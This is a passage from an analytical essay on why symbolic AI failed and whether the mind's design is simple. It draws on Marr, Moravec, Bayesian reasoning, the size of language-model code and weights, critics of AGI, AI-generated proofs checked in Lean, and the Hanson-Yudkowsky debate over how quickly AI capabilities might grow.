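The neuroscientist David Marr described more exactly what it would mean for an ability to have no simple theory. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, first gave the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies, as an example of a problem that does have one. A short definition specifies what to calculate, and engineers can then choose among several procedures for calculating it. Marr called such a definition a Type 1 theory. Other problems may be solvable only by many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description". He called a description of those interacting processes a Type 2 theory.

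Marr's example was protein folding. At any moment only a few of the forces on the long chain of atoms matter, but which ones matter changes as the protein folds. A theory that leaves out most of the forces will therefore go wrong at some stage. He suspected that telling an object from its background might be a similar problem, and perhaps English grammar too.

A Type 2 theory need not be long, however. A few physical laws govern every atom in a protein, for example. If thinking is like that, people might never find a useful shortcut for predicting it, even though a full description of the brain would be fairly short.

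Marr also warned against arguing from failure. Researchers can show that a problem has a Type 1 theory by finding one, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists. He added that a large, clumsy program can hide a simple theory, because its programmers have to make so many minor decisions. He criticized Newell and Simon's production systems for imitating people without identifying the problem that the mind solves. He thought researchers should start with what people do fluently, such as seeing, rather than with mental arithmetic and letter puzzles, which people do badly. If Marr was right, Newell and Simon went wrong by choosing the wrong tasks, which they could have done whether the brain was simple or complex.

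### Moravec's paradox

The contrast between calculus and children's blocks is best known as Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and movement. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence gave the newer example of language models that could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level but couldn't write down the answer with a pencil.

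Moravec's explanation was that evolution has had a billion years to improve seeing and moving, and perhaps less than 100,000 years to work on abstract thought. People find reasoning difficult because they are not very good at it, whereas seeing feels easy because elaborate machinery does it unconsciously. On this account, symbolic AI failed because it reproduced only abstract reasoning, a small part of the mind, without the unconscious machinery that supports it.

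The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox is true. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe, and many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers seldom discuss either kind. Leaving them out leaves only tasks that are easy for people and hard for computers, or the reverse, so the paradox seems to hold.

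Narayanan also mentions that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until neural networks suddenly improved at recognising objects around 2012. This damages Moravec's explanation more than the problem with the sample does. If vision had been hard because evolution had produced long and intricate instructions for it, a network with a simple, repetitive design should not have done so well. The network needed a large set of labelled photographs and enough computing power. Moravec himself attributed much of the difficulty to hardware. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he judged the average computer to be a million times less capable than people at perception, movement and common sense.

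The paradox is therefore good evidence that seeing takes a great deal of computation and experience, but much weaker evidence that the inherited instructions are long. The size of the genome also limits their length. Movement is less settled. Robots may lag behind animals because animals inherit machinery for movement that engineers have not matched, or because researchers have far less recorded movement than text to train models on.

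### Which assumption was wrong?

Symbolic AI relied on at least four assumptions:

- Thinking consists of manipulating symbols.
- People can write down the rules and facts that thinking uses.
- The machinery behind thought is simple enough to put into a program.
- The available computers were powerful enough.

If the programme needed all four assumptions to be true, its failure shows only that at least one was false. That leaves fifteen of the sixteen possible combinations of true and false, and in seven of those the machinery behind thought is simple.

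In 1906 the physicist Pierre Duhem made the same point about experiments in physics, and astronomy provides two examples. In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's laws and the list of known planets predicted. The list was missing Neptune, which astronomers soon found. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and some astronomers looked for another unknown planet. This time Newton's law of gravity was wrong, and Einstein's theory replaced it. The two failed predictions looked much alike, so astronomers needed other evidence to tell which assumption was wrong.

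Yudkowsky recognised this difficulty in 2002. He wanted to argue that early AI researchers were wrong to try to build intelligence without anything like human senses. But he admitted that "we tried it and it didn't work" was far too general an argument, because it would apply equally well to intelligence without two legs. He concluded that the argument needs a specific account of what the missing part does. The same applies to his claim about complexity. Anyone who says symbolic programs failed because they were too simple should be able to say which additional parts would have made them work.

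Independent evidence weighs against some of the other assumptions. The computers of the 1950s and 1960s were too weak even for methods that later succeeded. People could not write rules for recognising a friend's face, and Cyc's staff never finished writing down common sense. The experiments on language models suggest that symbols may describe thought only approximately. Any of these problems could have stopped symbolic AI from reaching general intelligence, even if the brain has a very simple design.

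### How much should the failure count?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of evidence, gives a rough idea of how much the failure should change someone's mind. Nobody has measured the probabilities in this example. It starts from even odds that the brain's design is complex or simple. With a complex design, symbolic AI was 95 per cent likely to fail. With a simple design, it was still 90 per cent likely to fail, because researchers had modelled it in the wrong way. The probability of a complex design, given the failure, is then

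$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.90} \approx 0.51$$

The failure has raised it by only one percentage point. The result depends heavily on the 90 per cent:

| Chance of failure if the design is simple | Probability of a complex design after the failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 51% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 25% | 79% |
| 10% | 90% |

Symbolic AI's failure could make someone 90 per cent confident that the brain is complex only if they believed the programme had about a nine-in-ten chance of success if the brain were simple. The four assumptions suggest a much lower chance. Even if the brain's machinery were simple, the programme needed the other three assumptions to be true. If each independently had an even chance, all three would be true one time in eight. Failure would then be 87.5 per cent likely even with a simple brain, and observing it would raise the probability of a complex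 design to 52 per cent.

Many failed projects may be little more evidence than one, because they shared methods, computers and often people. If a shared assumption was wrong, the tenth project was going to fail for the same reason as the first, and its failure adds almost no evidence. If ten projects had instead failed independently, each with the 95 and 90 per cent chances above, the probability that the brain is enormously complex would rise to about 63 per cent.

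The failure is better evidence about learned complexity. Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that about a million items would cover what people know. If they had been right, Cyc, with some 30 million assertions, should have had a reasonable chance of beginning to learn for itself. If that chance was, say, one in two, Cyc's failure would raise the probability that people know much more than a million items from 50 to about 67 per cent. This is uncertain, because some of what people know may be fairly compact but impossible to put into sentences.

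### "Artificial Addition"

In 2007 Yudkowsky published *Artificial Addition*, a parable about people who can add by instinct but have no idea how they do it. Experts have filled their calculators with tables of sums for numbers up to a hundred, so entering 200 + 200 produces an error. The experts disagree about what to do. Some want to enter more sums, and others want a machine that learns by looking at apples, or one that reads the web. Others want faster computers or a scan of a human brain. One thinks the problem is too hard for people to solve.

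It is easy to see why addition looks endlessly complicated to them. A table of every sum of two numbers from 0 to 100 has $101^2$, or 10,201, entries. A table for numbers up to a million has about a trillion. But the method that children learn at school needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. To add 278 and 364:

1. 8 + 4 = 12, so write 2 and carry 1.
2. 7 + 6 + 1 = 14, so write 4 and carry 1.
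3. 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, which gives 642.

The same method of addition works for numbers of any length. People who didn't know it could spend decades extending their tables of sums and still be wrong to conclude that addition is complicated.

AI has had cases of this kind, such as Reiter's short solution to the frame problem. Yudkowsky's example is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on networks of probabilities. For example, an alarm might go off whenever there is a burglary or a small earthquake, each of which happens on one night in a thousand. When the alarm goes off, the chance of a burglary is about 50 per cent. If the owner then hears that there was an earthquake, that chance drops back to one in a thousand. Logicians had proposed dozens of nonmonotonic logics to handle such changes of mind, but ordinary probability theory handles them without any special rule.

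Pearl's reasoning also applies to symbolic AI. A complex brain would explain the failure, as a burglary would explain the alarm. But slow computers and the difficulty of writing down know-how also explain it, as the earthquake explains the alarm. Once we know about them, the failure gives us much less reason to think the brain is enormously complex.

The parable cannot show that thinking is simple, because Yudkowsky chose addition, which he knew had a short rule. If he had written about people trying to reproduce a telephone directory, the experts who wanted to type in more entries would have been right, because no short rule connects names with numbers. Human thought probably includes some things like addition and others like a directory, such as the names of one's friends, which have to be learned one by one.

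Yudkowsky was also too dismissive of some of the experts he describes, because he thought that clever ways of getting around one's own ignorance never work. These experts suggest training neural networks without understanding them, learning from the web and using far more computing power, and developers of language models have succeeded by doing all three.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues ran an experiment much like the parable. They trained a small network to add on a "clock" with 113 hours, where 112 + 2 makes 1, and gave it the answers to 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. At first it memorised these and got the others wrong, but after much more training it got nearly all of the others right. The researchers found that it was representing numbers as positions around circles and adding them by rotation. Nobody had given the network this compact rule, and the researchers needed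 a lot of analysis to recognise it.

Even with a complete theory of addition, we would know little about the complexity of the brains that add. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* points out that people doing arithmetic use tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. A brain rewired into 10 billion arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, would outperform early computers a millionfold. Addition is simple, but people do it with complex machinery that evolved for other purposes, and the same could be true of reasoning in general.

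### Two hundred lines of code

Neural networks provide more direct evidence, because researchers can measure what a network contains before and after training. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program that trains a small language model and then uses it to write text. In *microgpt*, he calls the program's 200 lines of Python the complete algorithm and adds, "Everything else is just efficiency." Those lines include the network's structure, backpropagation and the rule for adjusting the weights.

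At about 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, the program is

$$200 \times 40 \times 8 = 64{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

long. One version, trained on 32,033 first names so that it can invent new ones, has 4,192 weights. At 16 bits each, these take up about 67,000 bits, so the model is about as long as the program that made it.

The program hardly gets longer for a bigger network, because making the network bigger only requires changing a few numbers. Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion weights. At 8 bits each, they take up 8 trillion bits, more than 100 million times the length of Karpathy's program.

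This comparison understates how much code is needed, since nobody could train a model that large with the program in practice. A more realistic example is Karpathy's nanochat, a fuller system for building a small chatbot. It has around 8,000 lines of code, or about 2.7 million bits, and for about $100 it can train a model that holds a conversation (Willison, 2025). Its standard model has 561 million weights, or about 9 billion bits, which is more than 3,000 times the length of the code. Both programs also depend on other software, such as the Python language itself, and AI companies write a great deal of additional code to choose data and to train models on particular tasks. But even a program a thousand times as long as Karpathy's shorter program would be less than a hundred-thousandth of the length of Kimi K2's weights.

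A model has learned less than the size of its weights suggests, since engineers can often round each weight to 4 bits without losing much performance. Still, the comparison shows that a system with a simple design can acquire a very wide range of abilities if it learns from enough data. The breadth of human abilities is therefore not, by itself, a good reason to think that people start with a complicated design.

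This result fits poorly with Yudkowsky's 2002 paper, in which he called neural networks "generically intelligent" but not generally intelligent, and argued that no standalone algorithm could replace a system of specialised parts. It fits Minsky's view better. Llama 3 has separate groups of attention heads that do different jobs in sequence, and nobody designed them. Minsky may have been right that an adult mind contains many different mechanisms, even if many of them are learned rather than evolved.

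None of this settles how brains work. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and a simple learner can imitate a complicated teacher. If people inherit elaborate machinery for fear, humour or friendship, its effects appear throughout their writing, and a model can learn to reproduce them without having that machinery. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games, so a simple learner does not always need a human teacher, but the rules of Go fit on a page, and the result may not extend to less simple tasks. Children also learn language from far fewer words than models do, perhaps because they start with a more complicated design.

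Evolution wouldn't necessarily have produced the shortest design that works, either. Yudkowsky quotes the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who argue that evolution has no special tendency to build organisms on simple and general principles. The human genome could hold a design thousands of times as long as Karpathy's program, and newborn animals' abilities suggest that evolution used some of that capacity.

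### Does intelligence have general principles?

Yudkowsky later changed his mind about what the brain can tell us about AI. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalls that a reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether his 2002 account of AI stuck too closely to the human mind. He replied then that engineers could not understand a completely alien design well enough to build it. By 2008 he regarded this as an excuse, and wrote that people who don't understand flight suppose a flying machine needs feathers.

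Yudkowsky had come to think of intelligence as a kind of optimisation process, meaning a process that steers the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes. Natural selection does this blindly, by trying things out, while people do it by imagining the results of their actions. This definition separates the question of how complicated the human brain is from the question of how complicated a mind has to be, though it does not explain how to build one. He still considered the human mind "a hack" that natural selection had produced, but he gave up the assumption that an AI would need a similar organisation.

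His explanation of AI's failures had also shifted. In 2002 he blamed the search for one simple principle, but "Artificial Addition" blames the lack of basic insights. Both explanations could be partly true, since a mind might depend on several insights. But he could not choose between them based on the failure alone.

*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* (2025), an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that intelligence has regularities that people could come to understand. Bees can build hives but not dams, whereas humans with much the same brains as their handaxe-chipping ancestors invented farming and nuclear reactors. If every skill needed its own part of the brain, people would have had to evolve one for reactors before building them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that something in the brain works across a very wide range of problems.

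Some writers compare intelligence to fire. Chemists understand why wood burns, even though nobody can predict where each ember will go. These writers also mention people with amnesia who repeat the same joke in the same words. This suggests that the joke comes from a stable process, which researchers could in principle work out.

The argument from handaxes to reactors is convincing against the idea that each ability has its own mechanism, but it doesn't show that the general machinery is simple. A workshop with two hundred different tools can also produce things that nobody had in mind when they bought the tools. Much of the progress also took place outside any single brain, as people used speech, schools and books to pass on what they had learned.

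Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a model like ChatGPT may have no complete short description, because the machinery behind a single behaviour could be spread over a thousand places in the network. The same may be true of an adult brain. If so, scientists might be able to describe briefly how brains learn, but not what any particular person has learned.

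## What does each explanation imply for building general intelligence?

Nobody can yet give even a brief description of how brains learn, but companies have built language models without one. We can therefore also test the explanations for symbolic AI's failure by looking at which ways of building general intelligence work, since each explanation implies that some should work and others should not.

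### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves drew a clear prediction from the brain's complexity. They were answering Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to outrun all human abilities by about 2045, an event known as the singularity. In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen and Greaves (2011) objected that fast computers would be useless for this without the right software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) lists three ways to get that software:

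- understand human thinking in scientific detail
- copy a brain
- create something equivalent from scratch

Allen and Greaves thought all three would be slow because of a problem they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each step takes longer than the last. They wrote that understanding the brain's structure was "getting harder as we learn more", as quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). Copying a brain would not avoid the problem, because a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy does not explain how the bird flies. Programs written from scratch had always been brittle. A medical program might contain detailed knowledge of the human body but be unable to work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance.

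Kurzweil replied within about a week. In passages that *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces, he used the size of the genome to argue that the brain's design must be highly repetitive. He said researchers would study how the brain's parts process information and borrow the methods, and denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. He also pointed out that much of AI had advanced without borrowing from the brain. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, went further and argued that people could scan and simulate a brain without understanding it.

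Developers of language models eventually built broad, flexible software without a theory of thought or a scan of anybody's brain. Allen and Greaves had treated such software as out of reach without a deep understanding of cognition, writing that without it "we can't create the software that could spark the singularity". They could reply that today's models have not sparked one, and that their forecast runs until 2045. Language models also easily make the inference about the tightrope walker. In a 2011 online discussion, *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, one commenter guessed that strong AI would probably not be far off once a program could do that.

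The blog that reproduced the exchange mostly agreed with Allen. It warned against simulating networks of neurons and then vastly expanding the model in the hope of reaching human-level intelligence, which it called "a dead end trap". Developers of language models did much the same, though with units far simpler than real neurons, and it has worked better than any other method so far.

A working system refutes the claim that nobody can build one without a theory, but it does not show that the theory is easy to find. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot began the theory of heat engines in 1824. Allen and Greaves may therefore have been right about how slowly neuroscience would advance, but they were wrong to think that AI could not advance until neuroscience did.

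### Does general intelligence require a model of the brain?

Some writers have drawn a stronger conclusion from the brain's complexity, that general intelligence in a machine is impossible. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith published the most detailed version within months of the release of ChatGPT. In simplified form, the argument of Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, goes like this:

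1. An artificial general intelligence needs to be at least comparable in intelligence to a person.
2. The only way to engineer such a thing is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts it.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
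6. Artificial general intelligence is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean, among other things, a system whose behaviour depends on much more than its last step or two, and which loses information if a model replaces particular events with averages. Human conversation has both properties. A remark may depend on a joke from an hour ago, and what people say on average at dinner reveals little about what one couple will say tonight. Landgrebe and Smith compare a machine with general intelligence to a perpetual motion machine, and hold that nobody will ever engineer even the general abilities of a crow.

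William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher, rejects most of this in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He distinguishes simulating an ability from emulating it. A program simulates someone's addition if it gives the same answers, by whatever method, and emulates it only if it also goes through the same steps. Landgrebe and Smith's argument requires emulation, but Rapaport thinks general intelligence requires only simulation. There is also no standard human brain to emulate. People's abilities vary widely, and a machine only has to fall within that range.

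Rapaport also thinks that Landgrebe and Smith set the standard too high. They write that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. People drive far less reliably than that, and a car that had fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough. The demand for prediction is also too strict, because people hold conversations without being able to predict what the other person will say.

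Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody can model a complex system also goes beyond their evidence, which concerns the mathematics known today. They answer that a solution would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus. That may be true, but it makes a solution unlikely rather than impossible. Rapaport adds that they come close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model predictively. On that definition, their claim is true automatically, but they have to show that the brain is complex in this unusually strict sense.

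Language is the best test, because Landgrebe and Smith consider mastery of it both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. They thought machines would fail at it because no sample of past conversations could prepare a program for new ones. Language models learned from samples of text and now converse about almost anything. They produce replies by predicting words, but they only need to learn which words would make sense. If someone asks whether the shop is open, a model can give a useful answer without knowing the exact words a particular shop assistant would have used.

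Landgrebe and Smith may still be right that nobody can predict a brain in detail, since even Centaur often mispredicts people's next choices. But they were wrong to suppose that engineers had to solve this problem first. Their claim about crows is harder to judge, because a crow uses its intelligence largely to find food and handle objects, and no robot can yet look after itself as a crow does.

### Symbols as a tool for networks

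If symbolic AI failed because symbols were the wrong representation, one remedy would be to replace them with neural networks, and another would be to combine the two. The psychologist Gary Marcus has urged combining them for many years, because he thinks networks alone reason unreliably and exact symbolic operations would correct them. The mathematics of October 2026 is a good test because it involved both networks and symbols.

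That month, OpenAI's AI refuted a famous conjecture about the combinatorial explosion. The conjecture concerns a problem called 3-SAT, in which a solver has to make a formula such as this one true:

> (A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D) and ...

Each letter can be true or false, so $n$ letters give $2^n$ combinations. With 100 letters there are more than $10^{30}$. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that every method needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c$ greater than zero. A clever method might make $c$ smaller, but the exponent would always grow in proportion to $n$. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The new method takes a number of steps that is, apart from a less important factor,

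$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

As $n$ grows, the exponent becomes an ever smaller fraction of $n$ and eventually falls below $cn$ for any $c$, but the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the constant hidden in the $O$, the exponent is still $0.75n$ when $n$ is $2^{64}$, and falls to $0.5n$ only when $n$ is $2^{256}$. The result therefore changes the theory of the combinatorial explosion much more than it helps programs avoid it. It also doesn't help with some other well-known problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

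OpenAI published the proof together with a version in Lean, a formal language with a program that checks proofs. Lean is symbolic AI's kind of software, since people wrote its symbols and its rules. "p implies p", which the Logic Theorist proved in three attempts, looks like this in Lean:

```
theorem same (p : Prop) : p → p := fun h => h
```

The last part means that if h is a proof of p, h itself can be given as the proof. The checker confirms that h has the right form and accepts it. It rejects a longer proof if any step doesn't follow, however convincing the proof looks to a person.

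People wrote both the part of the Logic Theorist that generated candidate proofs and the part that tested them. Now a neural network generates the proof, and symbolic rules test it. Symbolic rules for testing proofs have lasted much better than the hand-written rules of thumb that were supposed to guide the search.

This is a success for combining networks with symbols, but it supports only part of Marcus's view. Fortnow mentions that the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper, so the paper's informal argument went further than the part that Lean checked. *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also released other proofs that month without a Lean version. The checker was therefore valuable for verifying results, but networks could find difficult proofs without a Lean version of each. If Marcus's claim is that a network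 with a symbolic tool is more reliable than a network alone, he was right. The claim that networks could not reason well until people built symbols into them now looks wrong.

A checker also can't verify that a formal statement means what people intended. If someone trying to prove that there is no largest prime number mistakenly defined "prime" in Lean to include every odd number, Lean would accept a very short and correct proof of a different theorem. Gasarch is more concerned about such slips than about faults in Lean, and expects people to settle the matter by reading and rewriting the proofs. This happened almost at once with the exponential time hypothesis, when Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs. Connecting the symbols to what people mean by them is a version of Harnad's grounding problem, which Lean's rules can't solve.

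### Learning by acting

If lack of experience was the main problem, one remedy is to give programs more data and computing power, as the bitter lesson recommends. This approach produced language models. In 2025 David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argued in the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that it was reaching its limits, because models had already used most of the best human writing and a program that imitates people has trouble discovering what no person knows. A program trained to imitate the thinkers of 300 years ago would have explained the world with Newton's physics and had no way to find its flaws.

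Silver and Sutton want programs to learn from the results of their own actions over months or years, rather than from separate short conversations. They also want the rewards to come from what happens in the world. At present, a person might rate a model's cake recipe by reading it. That person can reward only recipes that look good, and may reject an odd one that would have worked. If someone bakes the cake and reports how it tastes, the program can learn something that neither it nor the rater knew.

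Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by trying steps and seeing which ones Lean accepted. Mathematics suits this method unusually well because the feedback is certain, and quick enough for a program to try a million proofs overnight. Their proposal is therefore well supported for mathematics, games and computer code, but much less so for problems such as how to run a school, where nobody can try a million options and results take years to appear.

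If Silver and Sutton are right, models that learned mostly from human records should be weakest at things people seldom record. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four similar ones, and tested 18 models on them. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

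The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent of questions right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all versions of a question. Some of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time will get four independent answers in a row right only about 89 per cent of the time.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with these questions than with text and symbols. This makes sense if the models miss the detail before they start to reason. Someone who glanced at the mugs and put the picture away could think for an hour and still not remember which ones were steaming. Kelly and colleagues contrast such mistakes with machine-checked work by AI on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow,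 and on the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

These results fit the view that the models lack experience. People who caption photographs on the web rarely count the mugs without steam. A child can walk round the table, point at each mug and be told at once if the count is wrong. But someone who thinks people inherit elaborate machinery for seeing would also have expected the models to struggle with pictures. If models learned to see reliably from practice alone, without any new built-in design, that would favour the view that they had lacked experience.

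*Humanity's First Exam* favours questions on which a mistake by a leading model would be surprising, so it doesn't measure how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use. The 73 per cent figure also depends on how many visual questions the test contains. A model that answers 97 per cent of them correctly can evidently do the task, though not every time, which is a smaller problem than the one symbolic AI had with a child's blocks.

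### Gradual or sudden progress

The explanations also imply different things about how quickly machines might become more capable than people. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. If intelligence is mostly accumulated content, progress should be gradual, because content takes a long time to gather and many groups will gather it. If it depends on a few insights, the group that finds the last one might pull far ahead of everyone else.

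Hanson's main historical example was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better tools, which would help them build still better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience of a thousand. If a small group with the right insights could have raced ahead, this one should have. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

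Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not fed back strongly enough into the ability to improve them. A mouse makes an engineer's work easier but does not make the engineer more intelligent. An AI that improved its own design would be better at making the next improvement. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 further ones, then a single improvement leads to

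$$1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$$

in all, and the process dies out. If each leads to 1.1 further ones, the total has no limit. A small change in the number can therefore make an enormous difference to the outcome, and nobody in 2008 could measure it.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about why people can do so much more than chimpanzees with a fairly similar brain. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that a modest change in design can have huge effects. One of the reasons Muehlhauser lists for Hanson's view is that people got ahead mainly by sharing culture. A small difference in brains might have been enough to cross the threshold at which knowledge starts to build up from one generation to the next. On this account, people's advantage over chimpanzees is mostly accumulated knowledge.

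Hanson's belief in the importance of content led him to defend Cyc. In a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, he agreed with Lenat that researchers overrated design. He expected any serious AI project to import Cyc's knowledge, and he thought programs would be able to use Cyc long before they could use ordinary human writing. One reader asked whether anyone really imagined an AI that would ignore such databases and go straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web.

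Developers of language models did almost exactly that. Hanson correctly expected that a capable program would need an immense amount of content, but he was wrong about where it would come from. Yudkowsky was right that a good learning method could make hand-written knowledge unnecessary, but he expected that method to come from deep insight into intelligence. The one that worked came largely from trial and error with increasing computing power.

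The evidence on speed is also divided. Hanson listed information leaks among the things that keep competitors close together, and so far competitors have stayed close. Anthropic released its own refutation of the exponential time hypothesis within days of OpenAI's. But some abilities have arrived very suddenly. In January 2026, Gasarch expected a proof of the unique games conjecture, another famous problem in computer science, to take 10 to 20 years, but it took about seven months. Whether AI can improve itself fast enough for one group to leave the rest behind remains open, though AI systems already do some of the work. Kelly and colleagues, for example, used Google's Gemini for coding and data analysis while building their test.

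### A simple core still to be found?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the old scenario of a sudden leap is still plausible, despite language models. In that scenario, as described in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), a small team with little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superhuman within days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes believes intelligence has a fairly simple core, a learning method far more powerful than today's that nobody has found yet.

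His main evidence is the human cortex. People invented language, mathematics and industry without a library of earlier examples to imitate, whereas language models got most of their abilities by imitating what people had written. Byrnes therefore thinks the cortex must use a better method. He also thinks the method is compact, because the genome is small and different cortical areas are similar. He assigns most of the brain's inherited detail to older parts such as the hypothalamus and brain stem, which supply drives like hunger. An engineer could leave out much of that detail and still build something very capable, though perhaps with nothing like human motives.

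According to Shapira in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes expects the more powerful systems to use actor-critic reinforcement learning. One part of the program (the actor) chooses what to do, and another (the critic) predicts how much reward will follow. If the critic predicted a reward of 5 and the program gets 8, the difference of 3 makes the actor more likely to repeat the action and raises the critic's prediction for next time. The program can learn this way without copying human examples, as AlphaGo Zero did with Go.

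Byrnes also expects language models to level off before they become truly dangerous. The proofs of 2026 count against an early plateau, since the models went beyond what any mathematician had written. Byrnes could answer that mathematics is a special case because a program can check its own work. But one learning method may not explain human inventions as clearly as he suggests, since each generation learned from the last.

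If Byrnes is right, a short program could produce general intelligence, as the founders of symbolic AI believed, but it would be a method of learning rather than a set of rules for reasoning. The short programs that train language models already partly achieve this. Children need far fewer words than these models do, so there is a way to learn from less data, but it may depend on a brain that evolution has prepared, and it need not be simple.
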